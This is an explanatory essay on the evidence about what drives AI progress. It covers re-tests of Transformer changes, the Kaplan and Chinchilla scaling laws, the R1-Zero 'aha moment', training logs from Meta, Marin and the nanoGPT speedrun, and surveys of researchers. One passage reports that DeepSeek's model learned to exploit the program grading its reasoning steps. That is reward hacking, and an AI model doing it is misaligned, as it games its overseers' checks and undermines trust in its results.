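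Narang and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Their code might have been unusual, but one of the Transformer's inventors had written it, and other teams had used it to set records. Narang's team might have programmed the changes wrongly, so they wrote to the inventors of 12 of the changes. The six who replied all confirmed that the code was right. The changes might also have needed different hyperparameters, so the team tried 25 configurations of one promising variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the configuration they had first used, and even the best remained worse than the ordinary Transformer.

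Narang and colleagues ran this last check on only one variant and otherwise kept the hyperparameters fixed, whereas Melis and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tuned every method separately. Testing with fixed hyperparameters shows whether a developer can add a change to an existing system and benefit immediately, but not how good the change would be after months of tuning. It also favours the standard design, which people have been tuning for years. Narang and colleagues reply that a really useful change shouldn't need special settings.

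Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the standard model three times with different random starting points, to see how much scores varied by luck. They also allowed for the number of tests. If each of 19 useless changes has a 5% chance of looking useful, the chance that at least one does is

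1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

Six changes seemed to help, but only two passed the stricter test, and they raised the average score by less than one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues then tried three times to train a model with 3 billion parameters using one of the two, HybridNorm, and training broke down each time.

Zhao and colleagues' other results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging than their title suggests. Seven changes that beat the standard model at the smaller size also completed training at the larger one, and all seven beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the larger standard model was trained only once, and if that run scored unusually low, all seven changes would look good.

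They also found that the *loss*, which papers on new designs often report, can hide a failure. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. One change to the attention mechanism made the loss only 2.4% worse but cut the average benchmark score by 16 points.

### The Kaplan scaling law

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the best balance from many small training runs. They found that the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the amount of compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

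In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that a model's parameters and training text should each grow roughly as the square root of compute, or about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla did better on almost every benchmark.

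Hoffmann and colleagues also offered a reason for the earlier error. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for long and short runs. Short runs therefore ended before the learning rate had come down, and looked worse than they should have.

Two teams tested this in 2024. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the error to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. They had left out the embeddings, a table with a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word that the model knows. In a small model, this table can outweigh everything else. Consider two invented models with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries:

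| | Embeddings | Other parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 12.8 million | 3.1 million | 15.9 million |
| Large model | 205 million | 6.4 billion | 6.6 billion |

The large model has about 420 times as many parameters as the small one, or about 2,000 times as many excluding embeddings. Leaving embeddings out makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song showed that Hoffmann's formula, applied to small models without their embeddings, gives nearly the same answer as Kaplan's.

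The other team, Tomer Porian and colleagues, reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected it step by step. They counted the computation in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out. They shortened the warm-up, an initial period with a low learning rate that had taken up too much of the small models' training, and they tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. These corrections led to Chinchilla's balance even without carefully lowering the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential. Although DeepMind was right about the balance, its explanation of why OpenAI had missed it was apparently wrong.

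Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger ones. Kaplan's rule therefore summarized the original experiments reasonably well but failed at the larger sizes, where developers most wanted predictions.

### The "aha moment"

In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1 that it trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. Its answers also grew longer, and in one of them it wrote "Wait, wait" and reconsidered its approach. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment" and presented it as a sign that the model had learned by itself to think for longer and check its work.

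Zichen Liu and colleagues tested this account in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They found the same kind of self-correction in DeepSeek's base model, before any reinforcement learning, and in other companies' base models. Answers in which R1-Zero reconsidered its approach were not reliably more accurate than its other answers.

Liu and colleagues found another reason the answers grew longer. GRPO, DeepSeek's training method, spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's length. If the penalty is 1, each word of a 100-word answer receives 0.01, but each word of a 1,000-word answer receives only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy stayed about the same.

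Reinforcement learning may still have taught the model to reconsider more often and at the right time, even if the base model already did so occasionally. In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait" and found that they became several times as common during training. The gain in the competition score is also undisputed. The researchers' mistake was to treat a striking passage as the moment when an ability appeared, without checking whether the model already had it.

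Other teams had trouble identifying the cause of similar gains. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Mingqi Wu and colleagues then found that Qwen models could often complete problems from this set when given only the first part, so the problems were probably in their training data. Only accurate rewards consistently improved scores on newly generated problems. Researchers who had tested their methods only on Qwen models could easily have mistaken remembered answers for better reasoning.

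### Explanations that held up

Bahdanau doubted that one list of numbers could hold a whole sentence. If he was right, attention should help most with long sentences. In the 2014 paper that introduced attention, the older system's translations got much worse as sentences grew longer, while those of the best system with attention hardly got worse. The inventors ran this test themselves, but the result could have contradicted their explanation.

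The Transformer's gain has also held up in a fair comparison. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with a strong version of the older design, an LSTM set up following Melis and colleagues, and found that the Transformer still needed far less compute. They counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so better use of GPUs can't account for the gap. The Transformer's inventors had also argued that their design gave information a shorter path between distant words. That might account for the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it.

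An older explanation may also account for HybridNorm's failure. In 2020 Ruibin Xiong and colleagues argued that Transformers become unstable if they rescale their numbers after each block of computation rather than before it. HybridNorm rescales afterwards in half of its blocks, and Zhao and colleagues think the deeper model made the instability worse. But Zhao's group made the connection after the failure and didn't test it by moving the rescaling.

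A gain can also last without any explanation. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested several formulas for one part of the Transformer and found that some worked better than the standard one. He offered no reason, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Narang and colleagues confirmed the improvement a year later. Shazeer was one of their co-authors, so this wasn't a fully independent test, but many other developers have since adopted one of his formulas, SwiGLU. Zhao and colleagues treat it as part of the standard baseline for newer ideas. Shazeer's report that he tried several variants and kept the best is more useful to a forecaster than an untested theory would have been.

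### Which papers get re-tested

These papers are not a random sample. Lipton and Steinhardt took most of their examples from established researchers, to avoid embarrassing students who couldn't easily reply. Other researchers re-test methods that are famous, that they use themselves or that they already doubt. A re-test that overturns a famous explanation is also easier to publish than one that confirms it. This selection could make the record look worse than the field as a whole. But a method usually becomes famous because it works for many people, and the thousands of obscure methods that nobody re-tests may do worse.

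Even the large comparisons test only a selection of changes. Zhao and colleagues picked 19 to cover different parts of the Transformer, and included only changes that somebody had already tested in a fairly large model. They found clear gains from two of them, but the number might have been quite different with separate tuning, a larger model or another list of changes, so the result doesn't show that about one in ten published improvements is real.

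## Machine-learning work recorded while it was being done

Re-testing a method can show whether its gain was real, but only a record made at the time can show how many other ideas its inventors tried and dropped. A few anthropologists and sociologists have made such records by spending months or years with AI researchers, and some teams have published the logs of their own experiments.

### Observers in AI laboratories

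The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among people who built *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. One of her sites was Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, where she and a computer scientist studied these interviews. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) describes problems with both the interview questions and the ideas behind them.

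In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe also reports that the builders used "work" to mean programming and solving problems. They hardly counted meetings, email, paperwork and looking after the computers, though these took up much of their time. She argues that they ignored the same kinds of activity when they interviewed specialists, which helps explain why their systems failed so abruptly on unfamiliar cases. If she is right, researchers interviewed about their own work will exaggerate how much of it consists of having ideas and testing them.

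Florian Jaton's *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021) draws on a four-year study of a university image-processing laboratory. Jaton divides the work into programming, "formulating" (finding the mathematical operations that lead from an image to the right answer) and "ground-truthing" (deciding what the right answers are). One group wanted a program that could pick out the parts of a photograph that catch the eye. Before they could test any algorithm, they had to choose photographs and pay people online to mark the important parts. Papers usually present such a dataset as the starting point, but much of the work in this project went into making it. Someone has to make such a dataset before an AI system can test thousands of algorithms against it.

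Which ideas get tried also depends on funding. *Managing Ambiguities at the Edge of Knowledge* (Hoffman, 2017) compares two university AI laboratories. One sought commercial money and took up adventurous projects, but its research was thin and erratic. The other relied on federal science agencies, and its research was consistent but narrow. A researcher in either laboratory could honestly describe the idea behind a project without mentioning that the funding had ruled out the alternatives.

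*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2020) reports on six months with a company's data-science team. Much of the paper describes people deciding whether to trust a number, a dataset or a model. When a result contradicted the team's intuition, the team had to work out whether they had learned something or made a mistake, as Dunbar's biologists did with unexpected results. This kind of judgement doesn't fit very well under either "insight" or "trial and error", although trials are of little use without it.

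None of these studies took place in a company that trains large language models. The builders Forsythe observed wrote rules by hand, and the data scientists mostly applied methods that others had invented. The observers also didn't count failed attempts, so a forecaster has to turn to logs for numbers.

### Restarts and repairs at Meta

At the end of 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta later released the 114-page logbook of the engineers who kept the training going. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures in two months. Each time, engineers paused the training, ran tests to find the faulty machines and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 machines in all, and the team inferred from this that software had restarted the training at least another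 70 times.

The loss also shot up repeatedly when it should have been falling. The team improvised several remedies:

| Change made during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate and go back to an earlier copy | Training recovered |
| Tighten the limit on the size of gradients (the signals that tell the model how to change) | More stable |
| Switch to a simpler optimizer | Progress soon stalled, so they switched back |
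| Reset a factor that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero | Worked in some cases |
| Install a newer version of the training software | More stable and faster |

Zhang and colleagues used warning signs, such as rapidly growing values in the last layer, to choose which saved copy of the model to go back to, but they had no theory of why the training kept failing.

Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the model was training for only 52 to 59% of the run. The calculations would have taken about 33 days at the speed Meta reported, but the run lasted 56 or 63 days, depending on the source. Meta gave that speed as a maximum, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

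Hardly any of this work was discovery. The team had copied GPT-3's settings as closely as it could, and its engineers spent two months on repairs. Repairs like these are fairly easy to automate. About a third of OPT's hardware restarts needed a person. When Meta trained its much larger Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, it had 419 failures in 54 days, and according to a talk on sam.onl (2026), software handled 99% of them. A forecaster who counts hours of human labour would see a large saving, but the saving would mostly have made training cheaper and less exhausting, not produced better methods.

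### Loss spikes at Marin

Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publishes its code, experiments and mistakes while the work is under way. In the summer of 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion parameters, using a recipe that had worked for a model a quarter of the size, but the loss spiked many times. Marin's retrospective lists what the team tried and, for most of the changes, the training step at which they began.

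At about step 56,400 the team tightened the limit on gradients. At step 72,200 they began capping unusually large parameter updates, and they also tried skipping them. At step 80,000 the spikes became unmanageable. The team then rebuilt the optimizer's internal records from an earlier copy, which helped for a few thousand steps, and tried Muon in place of AdamW, which also failed. Finally they added QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers attention uses to compare words, and the spikes disappeared.

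The Marin team took the idea that worked, QK-Norm, from other laboratories, which had already reported that it prevents spikes. The team had considered it at the start but decided against it because their smaller model and a trial of a larger one had been stable without it, a decision they later put down to "some hubris". Although the answer was already known, they spent weeks on trial and error because they hadn't expected to need it.

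The team also wrote a short version for the public, Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), which differs from the retrospective in several ways:

| Blog post | Retrospective |
|---|---|
| Persistent spikes appeared around step 70,000 | The team was already fighting spikes at step 56,400 |
| None of the early remedies helped | Some of them made the spikes milder |
| No mention of an accident | The team switched off one safeguard by mistake for a few thousand steps, which may have made things worse |
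| The model "needed architectural support" | Llama 3's developers seem to have managed without QK-Norm, so better tuning might have been enough |

Each change simplifies the story, and together they reduce it to one problem with one solution. The blog post is much shorter and links to the retrospective, but a forecaster who read only the blog post would be too confident about the cause.

Towards the end of training, the team found another fault. The model scored about 22 points below its weakest rival on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Some of the test problems had got into the training data in a different format, and the model had learned that format so well that it did badly on the normal one. Leaked test problems usually raise a score. If they had done so here, the team might never have looked for a leak, and might have credited the gain to a better mix of data.

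Working in public also affected the run. People following it told the team that the model was doomed, or that the spikes looked acceptable, and an outside researcher suggested skipping bad updates. A secret project would get less of this help, but its staff might be more willing to try things that could look foolish.

Even a running log can contain some hindsight. In Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the team describes a rising loss in its smaller model and its decision to add a small penalty on large outputs "and see if that helps", then reports that it did. The entry dates from 25 April but was last edited on 12 May, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which sentences were written before the result. Forecasters should look for a log's earlier saved versions as well as the latest one.

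Marin's logs are better than papers at preserving experiments that found nothing. Of the 16 entries in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* that have a written conclusion, five found no worthwhile gain. Three of those five tested whether carefully reformatted text from Wikipedia, scientific papers or a question-and-answer site would improve the final stage of training. Five in 16 can't be treated as a failure rate, because people chose the entries by hand and many have no conclusion.

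### A race with a public record

In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the project's own page, lists the date, time and contributors for every record. The table below covers the first eleven improvements, which cut the time from 45 minutes to about five between May and November 2024. The speed-up is the previous time divided by the new one. "Borrowing" means the technique or software already existed outside the project.

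| Record | Minutes | Speed-up | Main change | Source of the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4 | 1.43 | Better learning rate, newer way to encode word positions | Tuning and borrowing |
| 3 | 24.9 | 1.26 | The Muon optimizer | Idea and trials |
| 4 | 22.3 | 1.12 | Improvements to Muon | Further work on Muon |
| 5 | 15.2 | 1.47 | QK-Norm and other modern features | Borrowing |
| 6 | 13.1 | 1.16 | Muon's calculations shared among the GPUs | Further work on Muon |
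| 7 | 12.0 | 1.09 | New version of the PyTorch software | Borrowing |
| 8 | 10.8 | 1.11 | Separate parameters for reading and predicting words | Borrowing |
| 9 | 8.2 | 1.32 | Shortcuts between layers, other adjustments | Borrowing and adapting |
| 10 | 7.8 | 1.05 | Less precise numbers | Borrowing |
| 11 | 7.2 | 1.08 | More shortcuts, doubled learning rate | Adapting and tuning |
| 12 | 5.03 | 1.43 | FlexAttention, a newly released tool | Borrowing |

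Successive speed-ups multiply. The five records that came from borrowing alone made training 2.68 times as fast, the three that combined borrowing with tuning or adaptation 2.04 times, and the three on Muon 1.63 times:

2.68 × 2.04 × 1.63 ≈ 8.9

Most of the gain therefore came from ideas and tools that people outside the project had already produced. Even Muon, listed in the table as a single discovery, was partly borrowed. Its central calculation came from a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had a theoretical reason for it. Keller Jordan and his collaborators then tried various versions, and they say they settled many details by experiment in an earlier speedrun on image recognition.

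The project's own summary gives a different impression. It attributes the improvement to a list of 13 techniques, plus "many systems optimizations" in a single line. Some entries credit the papers that inspired them, but the list omits the learning-rate tuning that was part of records 2 and 11. An earlier version, ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, lacks the line about systems, although records 6, 7 and 10, which mostly made the same calculations run faster, together sped up training 1.33 times. That version names FlexAttention, while the later one names only the tool that replaced it. The summary describes the current program, so it is a poor guide to how the program became fast.

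METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026, by which time training took 1.43 minutes. Imported ideas had made it 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, imports account for

ln 6.7 / (ln 6.7 + ln 3.0 + ln 1.6) ≈ 55%

and inventions for about 14%. METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Those it called shallow or moderate accounted for a factor of 21 out of the total of 31. These ratings are a matter of judgement. For example, METR counts only record 3 as an invention among the first 20, not the later work on Muon.

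The proportions may be quite different in a leading AI company. The speedrun started from an old design, so there was a lot of published research to draw on. As that ran out, inventions rose from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones. A company at the frontier can't import unpublished ideas, although it can hire people who know them. The speedrun's model is also tiny, and some of the tricks probably wouldn't help a large one.

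Public logs at least let other people find mistakes. Contributors whose changes affected only speed didn't have to prove that the model still reached the target. One of them ran the statistical tests anyway and found that several records had narrowly missed the target. Jordan traced the problem to one of his own changes, which he had expected to be a small improvement, and let the records stand.

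### The attempts behind a success

The official list contains only successes, but some contributors have described their failures elsewhere. Three Yale students cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. One of them, djdumpling (2026), writes in *modded nanoGPT WR* that they worked on a couple of dozen ideas and that most made things worse. About a third failed after a single run. The idea that worked came from a published paper. It removed from each word's attention output a part that the model already had from the word itself. The first version of this failed too. The students then let the model learn how much to remove, and later applied the change to more layers.

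Experiments showed that the students were wrong to expect that the change would matter most in the deepest layers, and that they could drop it from one layer where the model hardly used it. So they had reasons for many of their trials but couldn't rely on those reasons. They were also working on a program that people had been improving for two years. Somebody who tried an obvious change in 2024 probably needed far fewer attempts.

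Another contributor, who made most of the improvements described in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, recommends testing many ideas quickly instead of trying to predict which are good, but also recommends studying the model's behavior in detail. Looking at how the model predicted one odd web address led to a better setting for attention. Another gain came from changing the number of certain parameters from 64 to 56 or 72, and the contributor can only guess why it helped.

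DeepSeek's researchers also explained why two methods, grading each reasoning step and tree search, had failed for R1. They found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit the program that judged the steps. Tree search had to consider far more possible continuations than in a board game such as Go, and limiting the search left the model stuck with mediocre answers. The researchers add that others might still make these methods work. Their account is closer to that of a usual paper than to a log, because they wrote it after R1 had succeeded without either method and don't say how many runs they spent on each.

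Researchers have occasionally tried to count the runs behind published results. In 2020 Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux asked authors with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences about their experiments, including how they had tuned their methods. Such answers depend on memory, and questions about tuning the published method will miss the methods that authors abandoned.

Computer logs give better counts, but few people have published them. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, uses the logs from one of Strubell's own projects, a language-processing model. She and her colleagues ran 4,789 training jobs in about six months, using nearly 10,000 days of GPU time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 runs to set a handful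 of records in the speedrun.

In a count of jobs, a crash after three minutes counts the same as a run of several days, so the count is a poor measure of the resources used. Jacob Morrison and colleagues, in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), weighted the work by its environmental impact instead. They found that developing their own series of models had about half the impact of the final training runs. Thousands of failed experiments can therefore use fewer resources than one successful run, if most of them are small.

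## Surveys and interviews about what drives progress

Few teams have published logs, and no log can show what would have happened with fewer researchers or more expensive chips. Investigators have asked researchers about this directly. Surveys and interviews reach hundreds of people, including some at companies that keep their records private, but many of the answers are opinions about hypothetical events that nobody could observe.

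### Five imaginary decades

The research group AI Impacts has run three surveys asking machine-learning researchers to imagine that the past decade had gone differently. The second, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, went to about 4,270 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. It received 738 responses, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. Each person got a random selection of the questions, so fewer than 738 answered any one of them. In the first, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, only 59 to 71 people answered each question about the causes of progress.

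The questions changed one input at a time and asked how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been. The median answers were:

| Imagined change to the past decade | Progress lost (2016) | Progress lost (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
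| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

The 2022 losses add up to 220%. If progress needs both chips and data, a shortage of either could hold up most of it, so the total isn't the kind of over-claiming found among co-authors. The differences between the two rounds could be chance, because they are small and there were few answers in 2016.

In 2023 AI Impacts widened the survey to six conferences and journals and got 2,778 responses. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents again rated a slower fall in hardware costs as the most damaging change. They rated halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress as the least damaging, although algorithms had tied for second place a year earlier. Nine of the ten years in question were the same in both rounds, so the difference more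 likely reflects an unstable ranking of the middle inputs than a change in the history.

Grace and colleagues think the answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver, because respondents gave substantial weight to every input. But they received suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, and think some respondents may have misunderstood the question. Someone might have entered 100, for example, to mean that all of the progress would still have happened.

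The hardware question also exaggerates the lead of compute over researchers, because it describes a cut of more than half. If costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a fixed budget buys only a quarter as much computing. AI Impacts chose these numbers because a 5-fold fall is about half of a 20-fold one on a logarithmic scale, but the question about researchers halves their actual number.

To compare the two, suppose that each halving of compute leaves the same fraction r of the progress. A quarter of the compute is two halvings, and the median respondent in 2022 thought it would leave 40%:

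r² = 0.40, so r ≈ 0.63

Halving compute once would then reduce progress by 37%, compared with 25% for halving researcher effort. The gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to 12.

The answer about funding doesn't fit well with the others. Half the money would buy roughly half the chips and half the researchers. If the two effects multiply, 0.63 × 0.75 ≈ 0.47 of the progress would remain, a loss of 53%, but the median answer was a loss of 35%. Different people answered the different questions, and some researchers might have worked for less. Still, the respondents probably gave quick impressions and had no common model of how the inputs combine.

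### Turning an answer into an exponent

Forecasters who want to know what a much larger research workforce would achieve need a formula, and the answer about researcher effort can supply one. Suppose progress varies as effort to the power k. In 2022 the median respondent thought that half the effort would have left 75% of the progress, so

0.75 = 0.5ᵏ, which gives k = ln 0.75 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.42

Ten times the effort would then produce 10^0.42 ≈ 2.6 times the progress. The 2016 median gives a k of 0.51 and 3.3 times the progress. The result varies much more between individual answers than between these medians. An answer of 10% implies that ten times the effort yields 1.4 times the progress, and one of 50% implies ten times the progress.

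This calculation stretches one data point a long way. Let E be effort and P progress, both equal to 1 in the real decade. All the curves below agree with the median answer, since they give P = 0.75 when E = 0.5, but they disagree about what happens when effort rises:

| Assumed shape | Formula | Progress with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | P = 0.5 + 0.5E | 5.5 |
| Power law | P = E^0.42 | 2.6 |
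| Logarithm | P = 1 + 0.25 log₂E | 1.8 |
| Levelling off | P = 1.5E / (E + 0.5) | 1.4 |

AI Impacts asked only about less effort, so its data can't distinguish among these curves. An earlier survey asked about more of one input, computing resources. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee report in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) that 51.2% of their participants thought unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress, so nearly half did not expect even a doubling. Under a power law, unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress. The answers therefore suggest that these researchers had in mind a curve that levels off, at least for compute.

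"Progress" also has no unit. In 2016 AI Impacts told respondents that the concept was imprecise and to answer about progress "as you naturally conceive of it". Suppose better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a task 1,000-fold over the decade. One respondent might count that as 1,000 units of progress, and another as three units, one for each factor of ten. If both say that ten times the effort gives 2.6 times the progress, the first means a 2,600-fold saving, while the second means 7.8 factors of ten, or a saving of about 63 million-fold.

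The question also didn't separate the effect of researchers from the effect of compute. Respondents had to imagine 500 researchers where there had really been 1,000, but the question didn't specify what happened to the other 500 researchers' chips. If the remaining researchers got them, they could have run as many experiments as before, and a loss of only 25% would be easy to understand. If the chips disappeared too, the answer measures the effect of losing both people and compute. A forecaster estimating the effect of adding AI researchers without adding chips needs answers that assume the first case, but can't tell how many respondents assumed it.

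The wording may have shifted the answers in other ways. In 2016 each question came with sample answers: 50 and 20 for the researcher question, 75 and 20 for the hardware question, and only 20 for the other three. The algorithm question also included a suggestion to imagine "conceptual insights being half as frequent", which equates algorithmic progress with conceptual insight, though better algorithms can also come from tuning and luck.

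Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The questions about the causes of progress had only one wording in 2016 and 2022, so nobody knows how much a different wording would have changed the medians.

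### What moved the field and what held up a project

In the same summer as AI Impacts' second survey, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked researchers about the field and their own work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET collected the email addresses of some 27,000 authors at US institutions and 3,900 people in industry. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia.

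Respondents rated how far they agreed that various factors had driven the past decade's progress and would drive the next. The table gives the share who strongly agreed:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

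Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. A respondent could strongly agree about all five factors, so the percentages aren't shares of the credit. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the survey, misreports the first figure by saying that 59% thought compute had been the primary driver, which CSET didn't ask.

Respondents gave compute much less weight when they described their own work. Asked about whichever of their projects had contributed most to their field, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected and abandoned projects for lack of data or available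 researchers more often than for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. Cheaper chips can speed up progress across a field without being the main obstacle to any particular project. Researchers also choose projects that suit the equipment they have. One told CSET, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." A question about abandoned projects will miss those that such researchers never considered. A small number of very large training runs may also account for much of the field's visible progress, while most respondents work on something else. Heavy users of compute were more likely to credit it with past progress, and CSET found that they more often made it their first spending priority.

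Vanity may explain some of the rest, since researchers who rate the importance of talent to a successful project are partly rating themselves. CSET's full report, as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, similarly warns that researchers' forecast of a shift from compute to algorithms "could be a reflection of the researchers' own interests", because they find progress through sheer compute less interesting than methods that need their creativity.

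By the same reasoning, the answers about the past deserve more trust than the forecasts. Researchers who would rather credit ingenuity still put compute first and algorithms last, which is a concession against their own interest unless they were repeating something they had read. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had been out for three years by then, and CSET used the phrase "a bitter lesson" in its warning to describe the superiority of compute over ingenuity.

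### A poll about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers in 2025. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% of 475 respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. According to Slashdot, the respondents came from the AAAI's own community, and the question was about "scaling up" current approaches.

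This result is compatible with CSET's 59%, because a person can believe both that compute produced most of the past decade's gains and that AGI needs something more. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. OpenAI's o1 used a new kind of training, but its scores rose with the amount of compute. One researcher might call that scaling and another a new idea, and they would answer the AAAI survey differently even if they agreed about o1. The survey measures doubts about whether scaling is enough, so it is weak evidence about how much scaling has contributed.

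### What researchers do all day

Interview studies have small samples, but this is partly offset because interviewers can ask respondents what they mean. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers. Owen, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, found them through their publications, professional contacts and referrals. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source models.

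Owen asked participants to walk through a typical day, not to explain a breakthrough. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but these tasks seemed to take little dedicated time. Everyone described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One estimated that debugging, broadly defined, took about 70% of coding time.

How researchers rank these factors therefore depends on what they are asked. A researcher who is asked what takes the time will talk about bugs, but may talk about the choice of topic when asked what decided whether a project succeeded. Published histories mostly answer the second question. Readers can't tell from either answer how many ideas failed, because a week of debugging might go into one idea or ten.

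All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how much this would help. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from a plain-language description, while one of the two pessimists called a 20 to 50% improvement from coding assistants optimistic. Owen showed them two sample tasks for AI agents, one of which was to change a model's attention mechanism and test the result. Both pessimists doubted that an agent that could do such tasks would speed up research much. One participant argued that researchers need to write the code for a new experiment themselves, because they have to notice every decision in it to understand what went wrong later. So part of the disagreement was about how research works rather than how good AI would become, as it was among the camps at Toner's workshop.

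### Nine hundred times the labour

The interviewers behind Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) used a thought experiment. In March 2024 they asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each member of staff, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times the mental labour, but the compute for its experiments would grow only at the usual rate. Most of the five said that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. They estimated the overall speed-up as follows:

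| Researcher | Progress that normally takes | Would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 |

With the exponent from the 2022 survey, the predicted speed-up is 900^0.42 ≈ 17, which is higher than four of the five expected. The comparison is inexact because 30 copies that think 30 times as fast are not the same as 900 ordinary colleagues. But it gives a reason to doubt that a formula fitted to a halving of effort holds for a 900-fold increase.

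The choice of compute as the bottleneck is less informative than it sounds, because the scenario combined almost unlimited labour with ordinary amounts of compute. If Forethought had instead multiplied the chips by 900 and kept the staff the same, the same people might well have named staff. The interviewers also asked about "bottlenecks" from the first question on, and followed up with a prepared list of ways around the compute bottleneck. One participant was "glad to hear" that others considered compute a bottleneck, because the alternative sounded terrifying. At least one of the five therefore learned the others' views during the interview and had a reason to hope they were right.

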